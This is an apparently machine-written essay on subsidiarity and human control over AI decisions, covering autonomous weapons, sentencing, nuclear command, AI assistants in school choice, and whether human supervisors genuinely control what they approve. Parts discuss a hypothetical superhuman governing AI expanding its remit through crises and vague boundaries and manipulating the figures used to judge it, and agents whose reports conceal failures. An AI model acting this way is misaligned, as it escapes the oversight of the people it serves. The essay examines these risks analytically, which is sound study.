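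The town lacks the authority to settle the matter, including the authority to make a choice that the company thinks unwise. A defender of human control might reply that the theory already protects the town, because the relevant reasons are the town's. The company does respond to those reasons, but it still doesn't let the town decide, just as a kind guardian can take account of everything a young man wants and never let him decide anything.

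Suppose the council takes the traffic lights back and votes to run them with free software that nobody in the town understands. The software keeps cars moving by making children wait a long time at the school crossing. No one wanted this, and no one can work out how to change it. The decision is at the right level, since the council chose the software and can drop it, but the system fails both tracking and tracing.

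Someone who holds the Catholic version of subsidiarity may object that this case fails their test too. The council has kept formal authority, but the software determines how long the children wait, and the councillors do very little that the principle could protect. On that reading, subsidiarity is worthwhile only with some human control. The European test compares levels of government, so it would not reveal the problem as long as the traffic moved well enough.

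The two approaches may also recommend different remedies. Under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule, the council has more authority than ability, and the company could use this as a reason to take over the lights again. Raising the council's ability would also satisfy the rule, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention training as one way to do so. Subsidiarity calls for trying such help before anyone takes the decision away from the town.

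## Decisions reserved for humans whatever the machine's accuracy

The principle of meaningful human control allows software to take almost any decision, provided humans supervise it well. Others would reserve some decisions for humans even if supervised software made fewer mistakes than people. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, a UN disarmament official, who told reporters in August 2026 that "some decisions must forever remain with the human being." She was referring mainly to decisions to take a life.

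Anyone who takes this view still owes a reason to the people whom the extra mistakes harm.

### Weizenbaum's claim and Huq's doubts

In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped that such programs could treat patients. Weizenbaum was alarmed, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do certain tasks, whether or not they can.

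Weizenbaum recalled a debate in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum disagreed, because he thought judges draw on a lifetime of human experience that they can't fully put into words. He also thought it was the wrong question, since a machine's ability to judge would not make it right to let it judge.

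Better software weakens the point about experience but not the point about what is right, though the latter needs a reason behind it. Weizenbaum suggested keeping computers out of work that depends on respect, understanding and love between people, and out of uses with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. His example of the second category was speech recognition, which many deaf people now rely on for live captions, so that category is hard to apply in advance.

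In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the possible justifications for a right to have a human decide and finds none of them adequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He would rather give people a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. For decisions by machines, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" decision that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, among 100 defendants with a 30% predicted risk of reoffending, about 30 reoffend. Huq thinks this right would usually be the best way to address worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

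Huq's right would help a defendant whose score is wrong, but not one who accepts the score and objects that software should not pass sentence at all. There are four arguments that might explain what is wrong with software sentencing that defendant, or with a machine killing someone.

### Someone has to answer for the act

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known argument from responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007), which concerns weapons that choose their own targets. In outline, it runs:

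1. If an attack kills somebody, a person must be able to answer for it, and take the blame if it was wrong.
2. A machine can't do this. It may print out its reasons, but nobody can meaningfully punish it.
3. If the machine chose the target, no human can fairly take the blame either. The programmer could not foresee the choice and the commander did not make it.
4. So a human must choose the target.

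A shorter version gave Stanciuc (2026) the title of a report on the UN weapons talks, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. A commander who understands a weapon's limits can accept responsibility before using it, which is what the tracing condition of meaningful human control requires. The law has similar arrangements, such as making employers pay for harm their staff cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong.

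Sparrow's defenders can reply that being liable for an act is different from being able to explain it. Suppose a weapon misidentifies a farmer as a soldier and kills him. The commander can explain why she used the weapon, what tests it had passed and where she allowed it to operate, but she can't explain why it targeted this man, which is what his family wants to know.

But the family may not get a much better answer from a human soldier, who might say only that he thought he saw a gun. The argument is a strong reason to put a named person in charge of every such weapon, but a weaker reason to have a person choose every target, unless the victim is owed a human decision as well as an explanation.

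### Judgement by someone who can show mercy

The argument from respect says that people are owed exactly that. It is clearest in criminal sentencing.

1. A sentence tells an offender that he did wrong and deserves to suffer for it.
2. Only someone who understands wrongdoing and suffering can say this and mean it.
3. The offender should also have a chance of mercy, and only someone who is free to punish and chooses to relent can give him one.
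4. Software has neither this understanding nor this freedom.
5. So a human should pass sentence, even if software would choose more accurate sentences.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, apply this reasoning beyond courts. They argue that decisions about humans involve "special emotional and moral considerations", and criticise the common argument that machines should take over because people decide so badly. A Red Cross expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) makes a similar point about war, objecting that weapons designed to target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

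A sceptic can point out that some judges have only minutes for each case, and that a judge may find it easier to pity a young man who reminds her of her son. Defendants who remind her of nobody then get less mercy for no good reason. If she jails an innocent person by mistake, that is also a worse insult to him than being judged by an impersonal procedure.

Courts can partly answer this by separating the facts from the punishment. An innocent defendant disputes the facts, such as whose fingerprint was on the window, and software could help a great deal with those. Mercy concerns how to treat someone who is guilty. A court could therefore use the most accurate tools available to establish what happened and still leave the sentence to a judge. Unequal mercy would remain a problem, though appeal courts can correct some of it.

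The fourth premise is also open to dispute. A court could instruct software to shorten the sentence of anyone who stole while caring for a dying parent. Defenders of human judgement would say that this rule gives every such offender a right to a shorter sentence, whereas mercy is what a judge may give when no rule requires it. Their critics would prefer the rule because it treats like cases alike. Studies of accuracy cannot settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether such mercy is good.

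For less serious decisions, a right to appeal to a human may be enough. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge decisions by AI, modelled on due process. If software refuses a loan, the applicant could take the case to a person who has to listen. Many applicants won't bother, and some won't know how, but those who care about a human hearing could get one, and the software would handle the rest. This right would not help someone killed by a weapon, because the challenge comes after the decision has been carried out.

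### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Software that judges accurately, and even kindly, may still lack the right to make the decision. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines a reply to an expert who claims power: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what her brother should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to choose his meals.

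Applied to software, the argument from legitimacy is:

1. Knowing better does not by itself give anyone the right to command others.
2. That right needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept.
3. Reasonable people disagree about which experts to trust, and often about what a good result would be.
4. So a machine's accuracy does not give it the right to rule.

One objection is that taxpayers' duty to obey a tax assessment made by software would come from the law rather than from the software's accuracy. Parliament can authorise software to assess taxes, just as it authorises tax inspectors, most of whom are also unelected.

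Parliament should decide the political questions itself, such as how heavily the benefits office should weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful grants. If parliament tells the software to find the best weighting, it hands over a choice that voters elected it to make.

Estlund's own theory leaves some room for machines. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to reach better decisions than chance would. He also thinks a flight attendant who takes charge after a crash has authority over the passengers whether or not they agree, and that those who refuse to follow her instructions act wrongly. Software that could detect which exits were clear of fire might have a similar claim to authority for the next ninety seconds. The legitimacy argument therefore reserves the choice of aims and the decision to delegate for people, but it does not require a human to decide each tax bill.

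### What nobody can undo

The argument from irreversibility starts from error.

1. Every decider makes mistakes, machines included.
2. People can correct some mistakes. An office can repay a benefit that it wrongly refused, but nobody can bring back the dead.
3. Software can repeat a mistake very quickly, and may make it in conditions that its testers never tried.
4. So a human should decide before a machine does anything that nobody can undo.

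In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Defenders of human judgement often cite Petrov, though another officer in his place might have trusted the alarm.

The main objection to reserving irreversible decisions for humans is that humans make irreversible mistakes too. If surgeons kill more patients than a surgical robot would, reserving operations for surgeons means more deaths. Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, as when a doctor waits too long to treat a stroke.

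The reply works best where waiting is fairly safe and nobody can test the machine properly. Petrov's case met both conditions, because nobody can test a warning system against a real nuclear attack, and if he was wrong, his country still had submarines that could retaliate later. But the reply depends on doubt about the machine's accuracy, so it can't support a rule that reserves a decision for humans *whatever* that accuracy is. It also supports a safeguard in only one direction, since a government could let software block a nuclear launch and still forbid it to order one.

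### Paragraph 198 and three machines

Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses decisions reserved for humans in paragraphs 197 to 200. Paragraph 198 rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to machines. The words "otherwise irreversible" extend this rule far beyond weapons.

- **Emergency braking.** A car's software detects a child in the road and brakes before the driver reacts. If it brakes for a shadow instead, the car behind may hit it and kill somebody.
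- **An implanted defibrillator.** A device in a patient's chest detects a deadly heart rhythm and gives a shock. The patient may lose consciousness within seconds, so there is nobody to ask.
- **An automated insulin dose.** A pump measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and adjusts the insulin every few minutes, including at night. Sugar can counter a dose that is too large, but the pump can't take the insulin back, and a severe overdose can kill.

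Read literally, the ban would cover all three machines, and many people would die as a result. One way to avoid this result is to say that a human made the decision in advance, as a cardiologist did by choosing the rhythm at which the defibrillator fires. But by that reasoning, paragraph 198 would also permit the weapons it most clearly seems to forbid, because an officer can choose in advance what kind of person a weapon will fire at.

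A better repair would look at what the machine is for and what happens if everyone waits. A narrower rule might be:

*A human must decide, in each case, whether to kill a person or deliberately do them lasting harm. A machine may take any other irreversible step only within limits that an accountable human has set, and only where waiting for a human would be dangerous.*

| Decision | Paragraph 198, read literally | Narrower rule |
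|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Defibrillator shock | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Automated insulin dose | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A weapon that selects soldiers to kill | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A ship's gun that shoots down a missile | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ordering the demolition of a family's house | Forbidden | Forbidden, because the house can wait |

The ship's gun may fire without a human decision because its target is a missile. If the target were an aircraft with a pilot, a human would have to decide.

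The first sentence of the narrower rule makes no exception for speed, and people will die as a result. An army attacked with faster, autonomous weapons could lose soldiers while an officer considers each target. Irreversibility can't justify those deaths, because they are irreversible too. The justification has to come from respect and responsibility. The person targeted is owed a decision by somebody who understands what killing is and will answer for it. Anyone who finds those two arguments weak should allow the faster weapon wherever it kills fewer people by mistake.

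### Where states have drawn the line

**Nuclear weapons.** Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" on 16 November 2024, according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. The statement, which appears in summaries of the meeting, is not binding, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to verify that the other is complying.

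A year later the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just the final order. This wider scope is justified because a president who launches after software wrongly reports an attack has made the decision personally, but on false information. The resolution also notes a French and British policy of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which covers the warning as well as the order.

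General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, despite the word "demands". The United Nations recorded 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against. Every state with nuclear weapons opposed the resolution or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

The US Congress put a similar principle into its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions (quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*). The passage is official policy, but its heading is "Sense of Congress", according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, and courts do not normally enforce such statements.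 Governments find it easy to reject launch by algorithm but have not formally committed to renouncing it, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

In November 2026, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping extended the idea beyond nuclear weapons. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any" military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions, as reported in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The first commitment is much broader than the second, because most military decisions are minor. The understanding is not binding, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government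 has explained how it will work.

**Autonomous weapons.** On 21 November 2026, the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons. They postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 members, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil and six other countries had proposed treaty negotiations, and Brazil's ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

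The existing laws of war apply to armies that use such weapons. For instance, an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine selects the target. Russia argues that these laws are enough. The other side wants a new rule because the existing laws don't explicitly require a human to choose each target.

It is also unclear whether the new instrument will reserve any decision for humans. According to ThePrint, a draft that negotiators discussed earlier in 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". An army could probably meet that standard by limiting where and when a weapon operates, while still letting it choose its targets. The Red Cross wants a ban on weapons that target people, which would reserve that decision for humans however accurate the weapons became. In a paper for the August talks, it considers the draft a fair record of what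 states agree on but says a binding treaty would need several further elements (ICRC, 2026).

**Courts.** Some of the firmest rules concern judges. France's 1978 data-protection law, a binding statute, forbids courts to base a decision that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates their personality. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology develops. This fully reserves the decision for humans, though through guidance from the top court rather than a statute. The European Union's AI Act says in its introductory recitals that final decisions in court must remain a human activity, but recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves. The act's binding articles classify AI that helps judges as a high-risk use and regulate it accordingly.

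Outside the courts, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. This right is binding but has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* adds that the regulation gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. Shany (2023) calls the right to a human decision in international law "putative".

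A rule that a human must decide can also leave the human with very little to do. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, with a human referee to review and sign each one. The referee would still have the authority to decide, but the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025).

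## Where an AI system stands among persons and institutions

A legislature only has to distinguish humans from machines to reserve a decision for humans. Applying subsidiarity also requires ranking bodies by level, because the principle leaves each decision to the lowest body able to make it. A family is below a town and a town is below a state, but an AI system has no obvious place in this order, because the model that serves one household through a parent's phone may be serving millions of others at the same time.

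People describe an AI system in at least four ways: as a tool of its user, as a subordinate that handles routine matters, as an arm of the company that runs it, or as a new tier above existing institutions. The choice of description matters when a couple asks an AI assistant to help pick their daughter's secondary school. Their city has forty schools, and they may apply to three. According to *Subsidiarity: A New Intellectual Virtue?* (2026), an essay in Front Porch Republic, under Catholic teaching parents are responsible for their child's education, and that responsibility should pass to others only if the parents are unable or unfit.

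### A tool of the parents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". A tool has no level of its own in a hierarchy of decision-makers, so if the assistant is like a calculator, the parents still choose the school however much they use it. Subsidiarity then favours using the assistant, since it lets parents who could never have read forty inspection reports compare all the schools.

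A calculator can add numbers correctly whatever the sum is for, but an AI assistant has to interpret "best" when parents ask for the best schools nearby. If it ranks schools by exam results, it has decided what counts as best before the parents see a list.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on the values of its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) imagine Claude acting "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant" in civilisation. They also want it to respect users' right to decide matters within their own lives. So both companies would leave the choice of school to the parents, whatever they call the assistant. In practice, the parents' control over that choice depends on whether they can find out and change the assistant's criteria for a good school.

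### A subordinate with routine work

The parents might instead treat the assistant as an employee, having it look up bus times and application deadlines while they visit schools and talk to their daughter. This resembles Pius XI's advice that a state should leave lesser matters to smaller groups and concentrate on what only it can do.

The resemblance is misleading, because Pius thought smaller groups had a right to their work. The assistant has only the tasks that the parents gave it and can take back. If it were one of Pius's smaller groups, the parents would wrong it by reading the inspection reports themselves when it could read them well enough, a conclusion almost nobody would accept.

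A subordinate can still gain real authority if its employer misjudges which matters are routine. When parents ask an assistant to cut a list of forty schools to five, it rejects thirty-five schools for them, even though the task looks clerical and they make the final choice. If it drops a small school with modest results, they may never learn that the school has the city's best music teaching, which their daughter would have cared about most. They could guard against this by asking why it dropped each school and looking at a few of the rejected ones.

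### An arm of the company

The assistant also acts for the company that trained the model, wrote its rules and runs it on its own servers. If the assistant counts as part of that company, the parents have taken their question to what Leo XIV's encyclical treats as the highest level.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company divides control. The model follows a chain of command, so when instructions conflict, those with more authority prevail. Users and developers can override the model's defaults, which apply when nobody has expressed a preference, but nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm. OpenAI publishes the rules and collects public comments, but its staff approve the changes.

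OpenAI also promises never to use system messages (instructions that users don't normally see) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Under this promise, OpenAI could not secretly promote a school in return for payment, but the promise does not cover a school-finding app that an estate agent builds on the same model.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, explains why central influence over choices could be dangerous even when the company means well. Governments and employers already use "nudges", which steer people without removing any options. For example, an employer may enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. An AI assistant could extend nudging to almost every decision and tailor it to each person. Koralus identifies several dangers, which would affect the school choice as follows:

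- **Parents can't compare notes.** If the assistant warns one family about a school's discipline and doesn't warn another, neither can see the pattern, and it is hard to start a public argument about it.
- **The city stops learning.** Families now choose schools for many different reasons and learn from one another's experience. If they all rely on one model's idea of a good school, fewer will try the schools it ranks low, and nobody may discover that it was wrong.
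- **Schools can game the ranking.** Firms already sell services that help businesses appear in ChatGPT's answers. The more families use the same criteria, the more a school gains by exploiting them.

Koralus also asks whose agent the assistant is. A health agency may put a gruesome warning on cigarettes, but few people would buy an assistant that showed them such warnings if they disliked them. An assistant that keeps steering its user in an unwelcome direction is probably serving someone else's interests.

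This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence on nudges is mixed. Koralus notes that some researchers found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. If nudges are weak, the order of the five schools on the screen may matter little. Leaving out the other thirty-five is more serious, because parents can't choose a school they have never heard of.

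Competition could also limit the company's influence. ITIF's *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026), from an American technology think tank, argues that AI markets are still highly competitive, and that subsidiarity is a reason not to concentrate authority at higher levels without clear evidence that individuals, markets and local institutions can't cope. That is a fair warning to governments, but a company's defaults are also a form of authority. The parents can leave a company whose assistant serves them badly if they notice, but leaving won't help them if all its rivals rank schools by exam results too.

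### Who can change the assistant, and where it runs

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) contrast agents that serve a dominant company with "agent advocates" that users control. They expect company-controlled agents to become the norm, partly because these companies already have the users and want a return on the billions they have invested in AI. One risk is that a family would find it hard to leave an assistant that had learned the family's habits over several years. Kapoor and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. If the family runs such a model itself, no company can change the model's behaviour overnight or monitor what the family asks it.

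Koralus wants much the same, including private systems that users own and a market with many to choose from. Walter Scheirer, a computer scientist, makes the Catholic case for this in the National Catholic Reporter article *Subsidiarity Catholic principle guiding popes through tech upheavals*. He argues that truly open-source AI would let a parent switch off its ability to do a child's homework.

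How far this helps the couple depends on the details.

| Who sets the default ranking | Who can alter it | Where it runs | Result under subsidiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, which hides it | Only the company | The company's servers | The company has taken over part of the choice |
| The company, which explains it | The parents | The company's servers | Help, while the company keeps the option open |
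| The city, to fill its emptiest schools | Only the city | The city's servers | The city has taken over part of the choice |
| The developer of an open model | Anyone with the skill | The parents' laptop | Help for skilled parents, but others still get the developer's ranking |
| A parents' association | Each family | The association's computer | Help |

Running the model on the family's laptop protects their privacy and prevents unwanted updates, but if the developer trained it to favour exam results, it will still do so. Koralus warns that models trained on the same data may be so alike that outsiders can exploit them all in the same way. Ten thousand families with their own copies could therefore still make the same mistake. A company-run assistant that explains its ranking and lets the parents change it may give them more control over the decision than an open model they don't know how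 to adjust.

The parents' association is a useful middle level. In *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?*, Conwill, Levis Scheirer and Scheirer (2025) distinguish control by the user, the community and the platform. They monitored what data common programs sent out and interviewed people about who should control it. Interviewees mostly wanted control themselves, but they accepted more platform control for browsers, search engines and social media, and also wanted more community control. The study concerned privacy, so it is only indirect evidence about school rankings, but an association could do the technical work that most parents can't.

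It would also know things that a distant company doesn't. Robbins argues in *AI and the Last Mile 2* that large central models miss local detail, such as the neighbour whose death metal band practises every Sunday. Assistants that search the web and read a user's messages now miss less of it, which weakens the argument. But they still can't find what nobody has written down, such as a school-gate rumour that the head teacher is leaving.

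Open models also have limits. Kapoor and colleagues expect big American companies to use licences to forbid agents that draw revenue away from their platforms, and note that Chinese developers must follow their government's rules. In 2025 they also thought agents this capable would be too demanding to run on people's own devices for some time. This limit is the most likely to disappear, as models become more efficient. Until then, families will have to rent computing power, and Kapoor and colleagues want governments to help make it affordable. Open models therefore address much of the worry about who controls the assistant, but less of the worry that everyone will get the same advice.

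### A new tier at the top

An AI system could also stand above the city. It might assign every child in the region to a school, because it predicts better than parents or officials where each child will do well. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an extreme version of this idea, without recommending or predicting it.

Rost's imagined system is far more capable than any human or institution across many areas of government. A constitution limits it to a defined field, and lower bodies keep authority over everything outside it. Humans can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and must renew its authority at regular intervals. Rost assumes it at least tries to do its job. The paper then applies six conditions, each of which Rost considers necessary, first to human institutions and then to this system.

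| Condition | What it requires | Human example | Result for the AI tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A justification of its power that citizens can assess | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and only new political theory could help |
| Accountability | Openness, a duty to answer questions, and sanctions | Central banks | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators, appointed for six months | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
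| Non-domination | The governed can contest its decisions, so it has no unchecked power over them | The European Commission | Fails, and only new political theory could help |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels can't, within limits that hold | National parliaments' "yellow card" | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Government can carry on if it breaks down | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

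Rost concedes that existing institutions don't fully meet all six conditions either. An AI system's failure to meet one is therefore a weaker objection than the word "necessary" suggests, and why it fails a condition matters more than how many it fails.

Subsidiarity turns out to support such a tier at first. Part of the principle concerns effectiveness, and gives authority to the lowest level that can use it effectively. If the region's towns have tried for years to share out school places and failed, this part sends the problem upwards. Rost sees the real difficulty in keeping the tier's remit small afterwards, and describes three ways in which it grows:

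1. **Legislatures hand over more.** The system assigns places well, so the regional assembly votes to give it the school buses, then teachers' postings, then the curriculum. Each vote is democratic, but together they leave the towns with little to decide.
2. **A crisis justifies a breach.** An epidemic closes the schools and the system reorganises teaching without permission. It works, and the assembly approves it afterwards.
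3. **The boundaries are vague.** School places depend on bus routes, and bus routes depend on where people live. A system in charge of places can therefore find good reasons to take an interest in housing.

Each needs a different defence. Rost suggests constitutional limits that are hard to change, emergency rules agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries. All three defences have to work at the same time against a system that can often show that a wider remit would bring better results.

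Rost thinks such a capable system would make it trivially easy to show that lower levels can't cope with an ever wider range of problems. This is true only if "can't cope" means "would do worse than the system". Pius's rule would leave the choice of school with parents who choose well enough, unless people's standards rose to match the system's results. The European test, as judges have applied it, would protect these parents less.

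### Does oversight need comparable minds?

Rost's central claim is that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability" between rulers and ruled, who have roughly similar minds. Without that similarity, citizens can't assess the ruler's reasons, overseers can't evaluate its work, and nobody can contest its decisions effectively. The first, second and fourth conditions in the table then fail together, whereas in a central bank they can compensate for one another. For example, a bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can eventually replace its leaders.

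Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw it. The risk scores produced by the COMPAS software are an example of the first, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges use the scores, but only with warnings about their limits. Disclosing the method could solve that problem, but disclosure would not help with a system whose reasoning no human can follow.

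Central banks and courts are a hard test for the claim, because most citizens can't check a model of inflation or follow a 200-page judgment. Rost answers that a diligent reader could follow the judgment in principle, and that legislators have economists to help them. In practice, a few outsiders, such as rival economists, appeal judges and law professors, check the reasoning, and everyone else relies on them. That supports a narrower claim than Rost's, because oversight then requires that somebody independent can follow the reasoning, but not that the governed as a whole can. Other AI systems might do some of this checking, and Rost accepts that several systems checking one another could change parts of the analysis. Citizens would then need a reason to trust those systems, particularly if companies had trained them all on similar data.

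A central bank and a court also differ in how much their reasoning matters. People can judge a central bank partly by whether prices are stable, even if they know nothing about its models. No comparable figure shows whether a court's sentences are just, so people must rely much more on its reasons. An AI system that set interest rates might therefore be easier to oversee than one that heard appeals, as long as someone else compiled the inflation figures. Rost replies that a vastly more capable system could learn to influence the figures, and could change the economy so much that nobody would know what would have happened without it.

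This reply is weaker where people can check an answer directly. If the regional system assigns school places, two families can find out whether they would both prefer to swap, without understanding how it made the assignments. But a family can't check its prediction that their daughter will flourish at one school rather than another. Rost similarly suggests limiting such a system to fields where people can judge it by its results.

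Rost also considers the objection that the test is circular because it applies democratic theory to a machine defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the six conditions aren't rigged, since they produce varied results for human institutions. Those results show that the test can distinguish between human institutions, but not that this machine could ever have passed it. The definition only requires the machine to be far more capable than people. Rost infers that its reasoning will normally be incomprehensible as well, but a system might find an answer that no human would have found and still be able to explain it step by step.

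### Could an AI system have a claim of its own?

Subsidiarity protects smaller bodies from interference because people flourish by acting for themselves and lose something when others take over. A parents' association has a claim to this protection because of what its members would lose. The argument is hard to extend to an AI system, even a very independent one, because the system has no members. To have a claim of its own, it would need to be the kind of being for which acting is good in itself.

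Nobody has established whether any AI system is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Anthropic wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude is one nor to dismiss the idea, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude, Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. Even a moral patient need not have a claim to decide anything. A baby's interests matter a great deal, but adults choose its school. If an AI system did have a right to run its own affairs, that right would not extend to deciding how someone's daughter is educated.

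The parents can still object if the state blocks their assistant without good reason, because the state would be interfering with *them*. Their objection doesn't depend on any view about the assistant's inner life. If the assistant had its own claim against interference, that claim would conflict with human oversight, which Askell and colleagues put first. It could also protect a company instead of the parents. The company could train an assistant to rank schools as the company liked, then object on the assistant's behalf when the parents tried to change the ranking.

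## Whether human supervisors control what they approve

A Nevada referee with five minutes to check a drafted ruling on unemployment benefits still has the authority to reject it. Her control over the ruling depends on how often she would notice and correct a bad draft. Supervision is nominal when the supervisor signs every decision but would rarely stop a wrong one. Reserving a decision for humans, or promising meaningful human control, achieves little if their role is nominal.

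### How approval becomes a formality

The simplest reason supervisors fail to control what they approve is that they have too many cases to review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged treatments that didn't match its list for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna defended the system as a way to pay treating doctors faster.

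AI agents give supervisors more to review because they ask for permission as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one request after another until they stop paying attention, which researchers call approval fatigue. More time for each request would not fully solve the problem, because a supervisor may have to rely on the agent's own reports, which can conceal failures. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper based on other people's studies, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts. It gives good reasons to expect supervisors to miss errors but doesn't estimate how many they miss.

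Supervisors can also trust the output too much, even when they have the information they need to check it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Missing information can't explain the drop, because the radiologists were looking at the scans themselves, though this was a laboratory test with no patients at risk.

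Errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects in an image. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If supervisors behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of a machine's errors when it makes fewer of them.

Supervisors may also lose the skill that checking requires. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% afterwards.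 The researchers did not run an experiment, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues worry even more about newcomers, who may never acquire the skill.

People who supervise an AI system in name only can still be blamed for its failures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns about giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The backup driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Federal investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. They also criticised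 Uber for doing too little about the inattention that automation tends to cause, which is much easier for a company to predict than for a driver to resist.

### When adding a human helps

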